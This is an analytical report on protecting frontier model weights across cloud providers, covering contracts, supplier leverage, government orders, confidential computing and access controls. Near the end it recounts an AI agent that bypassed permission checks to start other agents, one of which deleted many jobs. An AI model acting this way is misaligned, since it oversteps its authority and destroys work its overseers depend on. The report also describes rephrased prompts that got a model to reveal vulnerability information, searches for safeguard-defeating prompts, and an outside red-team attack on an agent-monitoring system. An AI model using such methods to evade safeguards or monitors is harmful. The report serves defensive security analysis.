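A developer should delete its copies at the old provider only after its work is running elsewhere, and should use an exact list of what to delete. In October 2025, a delayed automatic process at Amazon replaced a newer set of address records with an old one. A second process then deleted the old set as out of date, although it was now in use. The resulting disruption in Northern Virginia lasted 14.5 hours, according to Amazon's account, quoted in Willison (2025). Cloudflare, which carries and protects internet traffic, had a similar accident in February 2026. A clean-up job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses, as Haranas describes. People deleting files in a hurry can easily make the same kinds of mistake.

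A developer that encrypted its stored weights and kept the key outside the provider can make those copies unreadable by destroying the key, without the provider's help. Destroying the key does not erase weights that were in a running machine's memory, or any unencrypted copy that the provider or an intruder made. On a hosted model platform, the developer has to rely on the provider to find and erase every copy the platform's software has loaded.

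Confirming the deletion is harder still. The provider can supply logs and sign a certificate, and the developer can send someone to watch the provider destroy the drives. These steps give good evidence that the copies both companies know of are gone, but no inspection can rule out that a dishonest employee kept another. The provider may also have to preserve some drives as evidence for investigators.

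None of these steps recovers weights that a thief has already taken. The theft can make the developer's remaining service less safe, because someone with the weights can privately search for prompts that defeat the model's safeguards and then use them on the official version. After a confirmed theft, the developer may need to strengthen the filters around that model or withdraw it everywhere it runs.

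Leaving can still protect later models. If a developer sends a new model to every provider every three months, an intruder who goes unnoticed for a year could steal about four models. Leaving the provider at that point would keep the intruder from getting the fifth. The confidentiality benefit of being able to leave therefore depends heavily on how soon someone discovers the break-in.

### Paying a provider after leaving it

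A developer must pay for a non-cancellable commitment whether or not it uses the capacity. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended prospectus of 2 November 2026 lists at least $276.2 billion of such commitments with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The SpaceX terms in the table come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

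| Provider | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Main terms for leaving or using less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less; it can cancel for a material breach that Amazon fails to put right |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Anthropic can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
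| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after fixed periods ending in January and March 2027 |

Amazon's and Microsoft's terms would let Anthropic end its contracts after some security failures, but a break-in is not automatically a breach of contract. Amazon could argue that it had met its security obligations and that a skilled attacker got in anyway, and the legal dispute might continue for months after Anthropic's engineers had moved to another provider. Amazon could also repair the fault in time to keep the contract in force, even if Anthropic no longer trusted it.

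These commitments make leaving expensive but do not prevent it. Anthropic can withdraw its weights from Amazon and keep paying, which would cost about $11.0 billion a year if the minimum were spread evenly over the contract. That is about a twelfth of the $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments that Sean reports, although Anthropic also has $69.8 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September. Anthropic could probably pay both Amazon and a replacement provider for a while, but finding enough machines to replace Amazon's looks harder.

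A long shortage would also reduce the income that pays for all this. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from business customers who pay by usage, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. This gives Anthropic a financial reason to stay with a suspect provider until the evidence is overwhelming. Agreeing beforehand on who can order an exit, and on what evidence, would make that temptation easier to resist.

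SpaceX is easier to leave, but less so than it was. Under the terms SpaceX published in June, either side could give notice after the first three months. By October the companies had amended the agreements, and Anthropic's payments will rise from $1.25 billion to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the earliest departure has moved from about November 2026 to April 2027 for one agreement and the end of May 2027 for the other. Paying through a 90-day notice period for both would cost about $9.3 billion at the full rate, compared with $3.75 billion on the June terms.

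Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said his company had asked for the short contract term. Anthropic's most flexible large contract therefore apparently did not come from its own planning for a security emergency. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers, because SpaceX's capacity is costly and the contract is easy to end. If Anthropic chooses on those grounds, it could leave a secure provider and stay with a less secure one whose contract runs for years.

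In October 2025, OpenAI committed to spend $250 billion on Azure. How easily it could leave depends on how long it has to spend that money and what would release it from the commitment. Microsoft also keeps its rights to OpenAI's weights until 2032, so OpenAI might be unable to make Microsoft delete every copy, even after a serious break-in.

Before signing, a developer could ask for better terms, such as the right to suspend payments after a serious break-in and a duty on the provider to help with deletion. Some providers would find this hard to accept. Anthropic's prospectus warns that certain suppliers depend on outside finance to buy chips and build capacity, and lenders are likely to want customers' payments to be as certain as possible.

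## Limiting a provider's power to pressure the developer

A provider with leverage over a developer can weaken the developer's security without breaking into its systems. The provider could ask for deeper access to those systems, looser safeguards on a developer's model that it sells, or silence about a break-in. If the developer refused, the provider could withhold machines, raise its prices or stop selling the model. The best-known disputes between developers and providers have been about money, control and sales, so they are better evidence of how strong this leverage can be than of providers using it to weaken security.

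### What gives a threat its force

The harm a provider can do by withdrawing its machines is roughly its share of the developer's computing multiplied by the time the developer needs to replace that share. If a provider supplied 60% of the computing and replacing it took nine months, the developer would lose as much computing as it normally uses in 5.4 months. With a 20% share and a two-month replacement time, the loss would be about 12 days' worth.

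Diversification reduces a provider's power to pressure the developer, because each provider supplies a smaller share of the machines and the developer already has contracts and working software elsewhere. But a provider with 20% of the machines may run the only site large enough to train the next model, which would give it much more power than a 20% share normally would.

A threat to cut off service also has to be believable. A provider that cuts off a large customer loses the rent, may owe damages, and alarms its other customers. It can accept this more easily if someone else is waiting to rent the machines.

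A provider's small demands are probably the most dangerous. A developer would fight an order to hand over its weights, but it might let a few more of the provider's engineers into its systems if the alternative was losing machines in the middle of a training run.

A provider's leverage can also improve security. A provider could refuse to host a model until a careless developer fixed a serious flaw, but a developer with four other providers could more easily ignore the refusal.

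### How OpenAI loosened Microsoft's hold

OpenAI's dealings with Microsoft are unusually well documented because Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, sued both companies. GeekWire examined more than 200 documents from the case, many of them exhibits chosen to support Musk's claims.

In its early years OpenAI could change providers fairly easily. It ran its research on Amazon's cloud until 2016, when Sam Altman complained that Amazon was being difficult about terms, especially marketing commitments. He negotiated $50 million of computing from Microsoft instead. A year later Microsoft judged a much larger request too expensive, and OpenAI took that project to Google.

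The 2019 agreement ended this freedom. Microsoft invested $1 billion and received exclusive cloud computing rights and a commercial licence to OpenAI's technology. It also gained a veto over major decisions, including changes to OpenAI's structure, because these needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money, and Microsoft had contributed 85%.

Microsoft had influence over OpenAI without having to threaten its supply of computing. By January 2023, ChatGPT had reached its capacity of 6 million daily users, and OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, whether he had a preference about when to introduce a paid version. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman that November, Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary to hire him and his colleagues, at an estimated cost of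 $25 billion. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but Altman consulted its executives about candidates for a new board, and they objected to some.

According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, Microsoft engineers downloaded critical OpenAI software in 2024 without following the procedures the companies had agreed. A developer that depends on one provider can complain about such behaviour but has little leverage. In June of that year, OpenAI still needed Microsoft to agree to an exception before it could buy $10 billion of computing from Oracle.

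In 2025, according to The Decoder, OpenAI demanded an end to Microsoft's exclusive right to distribute OpenAI's models through the cloud. OpenAI's executives also discussed accusing Microsoft of anticompetitive behaviour and asking federal regulators to review the companies' contract, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Executives Discussed Accusing Microsoft of Anticompetitive Behavior*.

OpenAI had other computing suppliers by then, but they could not help with its most urgent problem, which was getting Microsoft's approval to turn its profit-making arm into a public benefit corporation. Such a company must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. Financing led by SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of the year.

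| Date | What OpenAI gained | What Microsoft gained or kept |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion of investment | Exclusive cloud rights and a veto over major decisions |
| June 2024 | An exception for Oracle | Exclusivity in other respects |
| January 2025 | Freedom to buy computing elsewhere, within limits | First refusal on new computing, and exclusive sales rights |
| October 2025 | Approval of its new structure, and an end to first refusal | $250 billion of Azure purchases and a 27% stake |
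| April 2026 | The right to sell all its products on any cloud | First release of new products, unless it cannot or will not support them |

OpenAI thus had to bargain for the right to diversify before it could get the full benefit. Six days after the October agreement, it signed a seven-year, $38 billion deal with Amazon. Foley (2026) notes in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* that OpenAI already had arrangements with Amazon and Google when Microsoft gave up its remaining exclusivity. Those alternatives, the possible complaint to regulators and the promise to spend $250 billion probably all strengthened OpenAI's position, but outsiders cannot tell which mattered most.

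OpenAI's spending was also unevenly spread, even with more suppliers. In the accounts that Cape Fear Advisors examined, about 81% of the company's cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its services) went to Microsoft.

### Anthropic's suppliers as rivals and investors

Anthropic has given its suppliers less formal power. According to its share-sale prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its business partners mainly hold shares with no vote except where the law requires one. A company organised by Anthropic's co-founders holds 50.1% of the general voting power, and an independent trust can choose most of the directors. A cloud provider could not easily use such shares to gain the kind of veto Microsoft had at OpenAI.

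Suppliers can still apply pressure through money. Google has offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in further financing until December 2030, subject to revenue targets and conditions in computing agreements. Amazon has offered up to $15 billion, in $5 billion steps, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones under the companies' commercial agreements. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) also describes $6.2 billion of older Amazon loans. When they fall due, Amazon can recover the money by reducing certain payments it owes Anthropic.

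If Anthropic left Amazon, it could lose future financing as well as machines. The two financing offers total $35 billion, about a quarter of the cash and short-term investments Anthropic reported in its amended prospectus. With that much in reserve, Anthropic could bear losing the financing much more easily than losing the machines.

Distribution may be a stronger source of pressure. Anthropic pays cloud companies a fee on nearly half of its sales (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*). If one of them stopped selling Claude, customers could buy it directly or through another cloud, but some would need months to switch. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could promote their own AI models in the meantime.

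Because these suppliers compete with Anthropic, they also have a reason to put their own needs first when machines are scarce, a risk that Anthropic raised in its prospectus. Forlini reported that Anthropic also told investors that what suppliers learn about its need for computing "could inform their competitive strategies". Knowing how badly Anthropic needs more machines also helps a supplier judge how much it can charge for them.

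Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic and long contracts with it discourage them from pressuring it. If Anthropic ended its contract with Amazon over a serious breach, Amazon would lose the rest of Anthropic's commitment. This threat protects Anthropic better against an open refusal to supply machines than against slow repairs or late deliveries, which are harder to prove deliberate.

### Musk's claim that SpaceX could take its machines back

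Anthropic turned to SpaceX in May 2026 because it desperately needed computing power. It had planned for tenfold growth, but in the first quarter its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Within the month, SpaceX offered all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

Musk had called Anthropic "evil" three months earlier. Shortly after the deal became public, he wrote on X that SpaceX would supply AI companies that took the right steps to ensure their AI was good for humanity, but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) reproduced the posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*. He presumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm and called this a new supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

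The companies' press release did not mention such a condition, and it was unclear whether the contract contained one (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). Later filings did not settle the question. On 29 May, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic. SpaceX replied that it did not have to file them because they were ordinary business contracts on which it did not substantially depend.

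Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its prospectus in October, including financing agreements with Amazon, Google and Broadcom. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists groups of these exhibits, none of which includes a SpaceX computing contract. Anthropic and SpaceX have both publicly described the contract's main terms, and their descriptions mention a 90-day notice period but no condition about harming humanity.

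SpaceX may have little need for a right to reclaim machines if Claude causes harm. Once the initial fixed periods end in early 2027, SpaceX can cancel by giving notice, without proving that Claude has harmed anyone. The right would matter mainly if it let SpaceX act before then or with less notice, and neither company has published anything confirming that it exists.

Musk has also given commercial reasons for wanting the machines back. On 28 May he wrote that SpaceX "might need it back" if computing became very scarce, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*. He also said the deal might end or be renewed at a higher or lower price, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. When an X user suggested in July that Musk could cripple Anthropic by exploiting its dependence on SpaceX, he replied, "That's not my style", according to eWeek's *Elon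 Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader*. His reply is reassuring about his intentions at the time, but it does not bind SpaceX.

Anthropic's dependence on SpaceX grew quickly. According to Cape Fear Advisors, an unnamed customer paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Anthropic spent about $10 billion in total on computing and infrastructure that quarter. If Bloomberg is right, roughly half of that went to a provider Anthropic had used for less than five months. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of Anthropic's machines than of its spending, because SpaceX's capacity is expensive.

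The same customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue, so SpaceX would also suffer if the relationship ended. Gene Munster, an investment manager, told Roytburg that the deal had an 80% chance of lasting two years and that the main risk was Musk's tendency to change his mind. Anthropic had reduced its reliance on Amazon, Google and Microsoft by relying on another rival whose decisions may be harder to predict.

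### When computing is scarce

A developer's threat to leave is weak if the provider can easily rent the machines to someone else. SpaceX argued to the regulator that it did not depend on Anthropic because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers", or SpaceX could use it for its own models. Even Google agreed in June to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for access to about 110,000 chips.

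Scarcity also lengthens the time a developer needs to replace a provider. SpaceX could hand over Colossus 1 within weeks because it had already built the site and did not need all of it for its own AI, Grok. Developers rarely find that much spare capacity. Anthropic's agreement with the chipmaker AMD, announced in July 2026, is for up to two gigawatts, but the first gigawatt is not due until the first half of 2027.

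During shortages like these, a developer gains more protection from machines it already controls than from other providers it could turn to. If every provider is full, a developer with five providers may have to give in to one that supplies only a tenth of its computing. It could resist more easily if it had work it could pause, or contracts that already entitled it to more machines elsewhere. A glut of computing would give the developer the advantage, since providers with unused capacity would have to compete to keep their customers.

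### One government over every provider

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all American companies, so a single US government order could bind all of them. Anthropic nearly faced such an order in 2026.

In January the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told his department to require "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic would not drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept, and it refused. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The label concerns the risk of someone sabotaging or subverting a system through something its owner buys.

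Hegseth first announced that military contractors and suppliers could not work with Anthropic, according to Communicate Online's *Google, Microsoft continue non-defense work with Anthropic after Pentagon blacklist*. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all do business with the US military. If the department had enforced a ban that broad, they might have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost most of its computing capacity at once. The formal notice that followed was narrower. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it covered only customers' use of Claude as a "direct part of" their military contracts, as Fortune (2026) reported.

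All three providers kept selling Claude for work outside the Department of War. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could offer Claude to every customer except the department. Google kept Claude on Vertex AI, and Amazon kept it on Bedrock and on GovCloud, its cloud for government customers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models*. Amazon also said it was helping customers move their work for the department from Claude to alternatives on its cloud, as The Hill reported in *Tech giants break silence on Anthropic* (2026).

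The providers therefore followed the formal notice rather than Hegseth's broader statement. Having several providers helps a developer when an order is unclear, because one company's lawyers may interpret it more leniently than another's. The benefit is much smaller when an order is clear and applies to all of them.

The courts have not settled how far this power reaches. In August a federal district court ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to uphold Claude's exclusion from the department's systems. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C.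 Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

A second dispute began in June, when the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June Anthropic announced that it was taking both offline. Adding providers could not have kept the models available, because Anthropic withdrew them itself. A provider in another country would not have helped either, since Anthropic is an American company and must obey US government orders wherever it rents machines.

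Amazon reportedly helped cause this dispute. According to media reports described in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026), Amazon researchers found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities, and Amazon took the finding to the White House. Some reports said Amazon had gone to Anthropic first. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find them too.

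Amazon's concern may have been sincere, and a supplier that tests a model and reports a danger can be useful. But Amazon also sells competing models. A supplier with such mixed interests can pressure a developer by going to the government, without withholding any computing. Buying a smaller share of its computing from Amazon would not necessarily reduce Amazon's influence in Washington.

### Leasing data centres instead of cloud services

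Anthropic Direct, the company's programme for leasing its own data centres, is meant to reduce its dependence on suppliers that compete with it. Anthropic's partners will find the land, power and buildings and manage the sites. Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, excluding interest, and expects the programme to take a growing share of its spending on computing, according to Forlini.

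A landlord with no AI models of its own has less reason to demand access to Anthropic's systems or to take machines back for its own use. If Anthropic also ran the control plane, the landlord could not use it to inspect or move Anthropic's work. But the landlord's staff could still reach the machines, and the landlord could threaten to delay repairs or cut off power.

Replacing a landlord could also take longer than moving work between clouds. TeraWulf, a data-centre company, has leased Anthropic about 401 megawatts of capacity for twenty years, with delivery from late 2027 into 2028. If Anthropic's relationship with a landlord of that size broke down, it might need more than a year to have another site built. But once the leased site was running, the landlord would depend heavily on Anthropic's rent, which should make it cautious about starting a dispute.

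Anthropic's lenders could apply pressure too. Broadcom leases chips to an Anthropic subsidiary and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent as notes, or promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period", and the interest is added to the debt. Because Broadcom is both lessor and lender, a dispute over the lease could affect the loan, and vice versa.

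Outsiders would struggle to work out how much power each company has. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found 18 relationships between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, but only four that both sides name in their filings. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, yet its prospectus does not mention Akamai. The published financing agreements also omit the revenue targets Google set and the capacity thresholds for releasing Amazon's money. An overseer would need those figures to judge how hard either company could press Anthropic.

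Even with Anthropic Direct, Anthropic will still depend on Google. It expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for further capacity that uses Google's TPU chips, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. Other companies will also supply that capacity, but Google designs the chips for all of it. Google's conditional support for loans in Anthropic's data-centre expansion could also give Google some influence over buildings outside its own cloud.

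## How Anthropic and OpenAI protect models across their providers

Even if a developer spreads its contracts across suppliers, keeps cash in reserve and leases its own buildings, people it does not employ will still have access to the machines that run its models. Several protections reduce the risk at each provider that these people, or anyone who breaks into their systems, will steal the weights. One of these protections works better with two providers than with one.

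### Encrypted weights and sealed machines

Encryption protects stored weights, but a machine needs the key to run the model, and whoever controls an ordinary machine can take the key from it.

Confidential computing hardware runs the model in an enclave, an isolated part of the machine whose encrypted memory even the operating system cannot read. It also disables the debugging tools that engineers normally use to watch a program run.

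Before releasing the key, the developer uses attestation to verify that it is dealing with a real enclave running the right program. As the machine starts, the hardware calculates and signs a list of fingerprints of the machine's software, from the start-up process to the program in the enclave. The developer compares this list with fingerprints of the program it approved, and releases the key only if they match.

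*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a design that combines these protections. Irregular explains that the developer wants to hide its weights, the customer wants to hide its data, and the provider wants to assure both that it can see neither.

### One request, from key release to answer

Suppose a hospital uses a developer's model through a provider's hosted model platform. The developer has already encrypted the weights with a data key and placed them in the provider's storage. It has also locked the data key with a second key, which stays inside a key service. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the hospital then gets its answer as follows:

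1. A program on the provider's machine starts the enclave. The enclave can communicate with the outside world only through one narrow channel.
2. The enclave copies in the encrypted weights and the locked data key.
3. The enclave creates a pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it. The signed attestation document includes the public key as well as the software's fingerprints.
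4. The enclave sends the document and the locked data key to the key service, which checks the signature and the fingerprints. If both are correct, the service unlocks the data key, encrypts it with the enclave's public key and sends it back.
5. The enclave recovers the data key, decrypts the weights and loads the model into an AI chip.
6. The hospital's software checks an attestation document from the enclave, then encrypts its question so that only the enclave can read it.
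7. The enclave decrypts the question and runs the model. It then encrypts the answer for the hospital.

Steps 1 to 5 happen when a machine loads the model, while steps 6 and 7 repeat for every question.

With this design, if the hospital does not encrypt its question for the enclave, the provider can see the question but still cannot see the weights. A system can also protect questions while leaving the weights exposed, so a provider's promise that its staff cannot read customers' prompts is little evidence that the weights are safe. Google Cloud, for instance, offers tools that let a customer's application check a server and send it prompts that only that server can decrypt.

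Developers need the right code as well as the right chips. Stanford researchers found no ready-made code for protecting a conversation all the way from a laptop to an Nvidia H100 chip in the cloud, so they had to build their own prototype, which Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes.

Loading the model into the chip is particularly delicate. The H100 has confidential computing features, so the weights can travel to it encrypted. Engineers can attach a chip without such features to the enclave, but the weights then travel from the main processor to the chip unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this approach as "not airtight". They also don't cover the connections between AI chips, which a developer would have to secure separately because a frontier model runs on many chips at once. Anthropic would have to secure both the loading and these connections for each of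 its four families of chips.

### Who holds the keys

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service.

| Where the key service runs | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The provider that runs the model | Easy to set up, often with built-in support for enclaves | The provider, or a thief who takes over the developer's administrator account, could unlock the weights |
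| A machine the developer controls, possibly at another provider | The provider that runs the model cannot change the rules for releasing keys | The developer has to build a secure service, check attestations correctly and protect the connection |
| Inside the enclave | The key never leaves the sealed memory | It is hard to build, partly because some enclaves have no permanent storage |

The provider's key service is the most convenient option, but using it can undo much of the protection. Someone who took over a developer's Amazon administrator account could find the encrypted weights, identify the key and edit the policy that controls who may use the key, all without having to break the encryption or the enclave.

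Using two providers can help here, because one can store the encrypted weights while the other runs the key service. A thief would have to break into both to read the stored copy. If each provider has the 2% annual risk assumed earlier and the break-ins are independent, the chance of both happening in the same year is 0.04%. This does not protect weights already decrypted in a running enclave, and the benefit is lost if the second provider holds its own readable copy of the same model.

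The arrangement reduces availability. If the provider with the key service fails, machines elsewhere can keep running a model they have already loaded, but new machines cannot load it. A second key service would remove this weakness but give attackers another target.

RAND's two highest security levels effectively require the developer to keep the key inside the enclave. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline until someone needs to load the weights. This arrangement would suit an emergency backup at another provider, as long as the developer regularly practised turning the service on.

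A developer that leaves a provider also has to remove retired enclaves from the approved list at every key service. Otherwise, an attacker could start an old enclave program with a known flaw, pass attestation and take the weights. The developer should delete the encrypted files too, since a thief could keep a copy in the hope of obtaining the key later.

### What attestation leaves to trust

A developer can check that an attestation document has a valid signature and lists the right software, but it has to trust that the signing key has not leaked and that the hardware measured the software accurately. Attestation also does not show whether the approved software has flaws that could leak the weights.

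The developer and the provider can both inspect the program's source code. Each can then build the program and compare the results, which should be identical if they have set up the build process carefully. If only one company built the program, it could add something that the other never saw.

The tools used to build the enclave program also need protection. At a 2016 security conference, researchers showed that some tools for building enclaves came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have tampered with them. A developer that uses one enclave program at every provider has less code to check, but an attacker who corrupts that program could reach the weights at all of them.

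Researchers with physical access have broken some confidential computing hardware, and Intel and AMD have responded that they don't design those products to stop such attacks. Confidential computing therefore protects better against a provider's administrator working remotely than against a skilled technician with time alone beside the machine. The developer still depends heavily on the provider's guards, cameras and staff checks to stop the technician.

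Outside reviews can reduce how much a developer must take on trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon promises in its service terms that its operators cannot access data on its Nitro machines, and that the security firm NCC Group has reviewed that claim. Google and Microsoft sell confidential computing under different names, and a developer would need to look for equivalent evidence about each.

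### Controls around the machines

In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits on outgoing data preliminary. It hoped to lower them enough that a thief would struggle to finish copying a model before someone noticed. To set the limits, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

A transfer limit at each site is weaker if a thief gets into several. In the earlier example, copying a model from one site took about 28 hours, but a thief inside five sites could copy a different fifth from each and finish in less than six, unless the developer also watches the combined traffic. The developer also has to allow some large transfers to send new models to its providers. It can test a limit by trying to send out a large harmless file, but it has to trust the provider to stop someone from removing a drive.

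Requiring a second person to approve access protects model weights from a single dishonest employee or stolen account. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023) recommends that nobody have permanent access to critical systems. Employees would instead ask a colleague for temporary access and explain why they need it for their work. By May 2025, Anthropic required employees seeking access to its model weights to sign in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access expired automatically.

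A developer can check its own approval records and test whether one employee can get around the rule, but it cannot easily check whether the provider's administrators have another route to the same machines. The provider needs a similar rule for its own staff, and the developer has to rely on audits to know whether the staff follow it.

If a developer uses separate credentials for each provider, a key or password stolen at one does not work at another. The developer can test this by trying each provider's credentials at the others. It should also test whether one administrator account can create new credentials at every provider, because anyone who stole that account could then get into all of them. The developer still has to trust each provider to limit the master credentials its own staff hold.

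An incident at Anthropic's data-labelling vendors shows why credentials should give access to as little as possible. In April 2026, contractors there exploited a flaw to obtain an Anthropic API key. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which remained accessible for about two weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the company's report. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody gained access to the model weights.

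Central logging collects records from every provider, so one team can notice when the same suspicious account appears at several of them. A developer can test it by doing something harmless but unusual at each site and checking that an alert arrives. The developer depends on the provider for records of what the provider's administrators do beneath the developer's software.

Developers can also leave gaps in logging themselves. The blogger's summary describes a case in which Anthropic did not log an employee's AI use. The employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents without the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

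A developer has to test its defences at every site, because a setting that works at one provider may be missing at another. It can hire people to attack its own accounts, software and network limits, but a provider is unlikely to let one customer attack the control plane that serves all the others. The developer has to rely on tests the provider arranges for that layer.

Outside testers can find weaknesses that a company has missed. A staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has fixed some of them.

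### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections contains its clearest statement about outside providers. It requires partners to apply security controls equivalent to its own, including:

- sign-in with more than one proof of identity, and access limited by job
- review of code by more than one person
- checks that nobody has altered files
- separation from other customers' systems
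- protection against insiders
- audit logs and simulated attacks
- approval before anyone gains access to a model deployment

The requirement for protection against insiders matters because of the later dispute over whether ASL-3 covers a provider's own staff. The report does not show how well each partner met these requirements, and it predates Anthropic's deals with Microsoft, SpaceX and Volta. It also does not mention confidential computing or separate credentials for each provider, although Anthropic described only some of the more than 100 new controls it said it had introduced.

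Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy no longer requires the company to document how its models will meet the standard in a partner's environment. Anthropic's promise to maintain the ASL-3 protections arguably covers its requirements for partners, but an overseer now has less documentation to request when Anthropic adds a provider.

Anthropic's current policy newly requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months, describe the protections it uses, and either keep to that description or report important changes. Anthropic can remove sensitive details from the public version but must disclose any removals. At least 200 employees receive the full version.

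The August 2026 edition lists ten controls on the weights, according to the blogger's summary. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people, restrictions on where in the cloud weights may be stored, central monitoring, and hourly sign-in checks for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic has removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without saying which six. Hiding weaknesses from attackers is reasonable, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how well those controls work.

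In the same edition, Anthropic accepts much of the objection to supplier diversification. It expects its model weights to become harder to protect as its attack surface grows, because its new computing capacity comes from providers whose security is at different stages of maturity. It also expects thieves to have more reason to steal the weights as it blocks other ways of using its models without safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet stop the most capable state attackers, and says no other frontier AI developer can either.

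Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, first published in December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53, a law on transparency in frontier AI. According to Anthropic, it covers how the company protects weights and responds to safety incidents. A promise about providers' security would be stronger in this framework than in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary.

Anthropic's Transparency Hub adds that suppliers must hold their own suppliers to standards equivalent to Anthropic's code of conduct, which includes data protection. This matters for Anthropic Direct because its outside partners may hire their own contractors.

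Anthropic helped write a design for confidential inference, but this does not show that it runs Claude that way. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* says Anthropic is probably building such a system, and gives a roughly 70% chance that both Anthropic and OpenAI will launch one by mid-2027. This is an outsider's forecast, so it is weak evidence about what either company does now.

### What OpenAI has disclosed

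In 2023 OpenAI stated that it shared the weights of its unreleased models only with Microsoft. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time, so the statement is not evidence of where the weights are now.

In May 2024 OpenAI published proposals for securing AI infrastructure. It wanted each AI chip to have its own cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt model weights that only particular chips could decrypt. Its other proposals included stronger isolation between networks and tighter physical security in data centres. OpenAI presented these as goals that would require research and investment, so the proposals do not show that it already had these protections.

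A month later OpenAI described the systems it used for research, which ran on Azure. Employees received temporary access to sensitive resources, and more than one person had to approve access to storage that held research models. The systems could send data only to approved internet addresses. OpenAI was describing its actual practice, but it published the description before it began using Google's machines or Bedrock.

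OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models, sets security requirements for models the company considers highly capable in dangerous fields. The April 2025 version covers access management, secure software development, monitoring and independent audits. ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, was the first released system that OpenAI treated as highly capable in biology, according to the system card, the safety document published with it.

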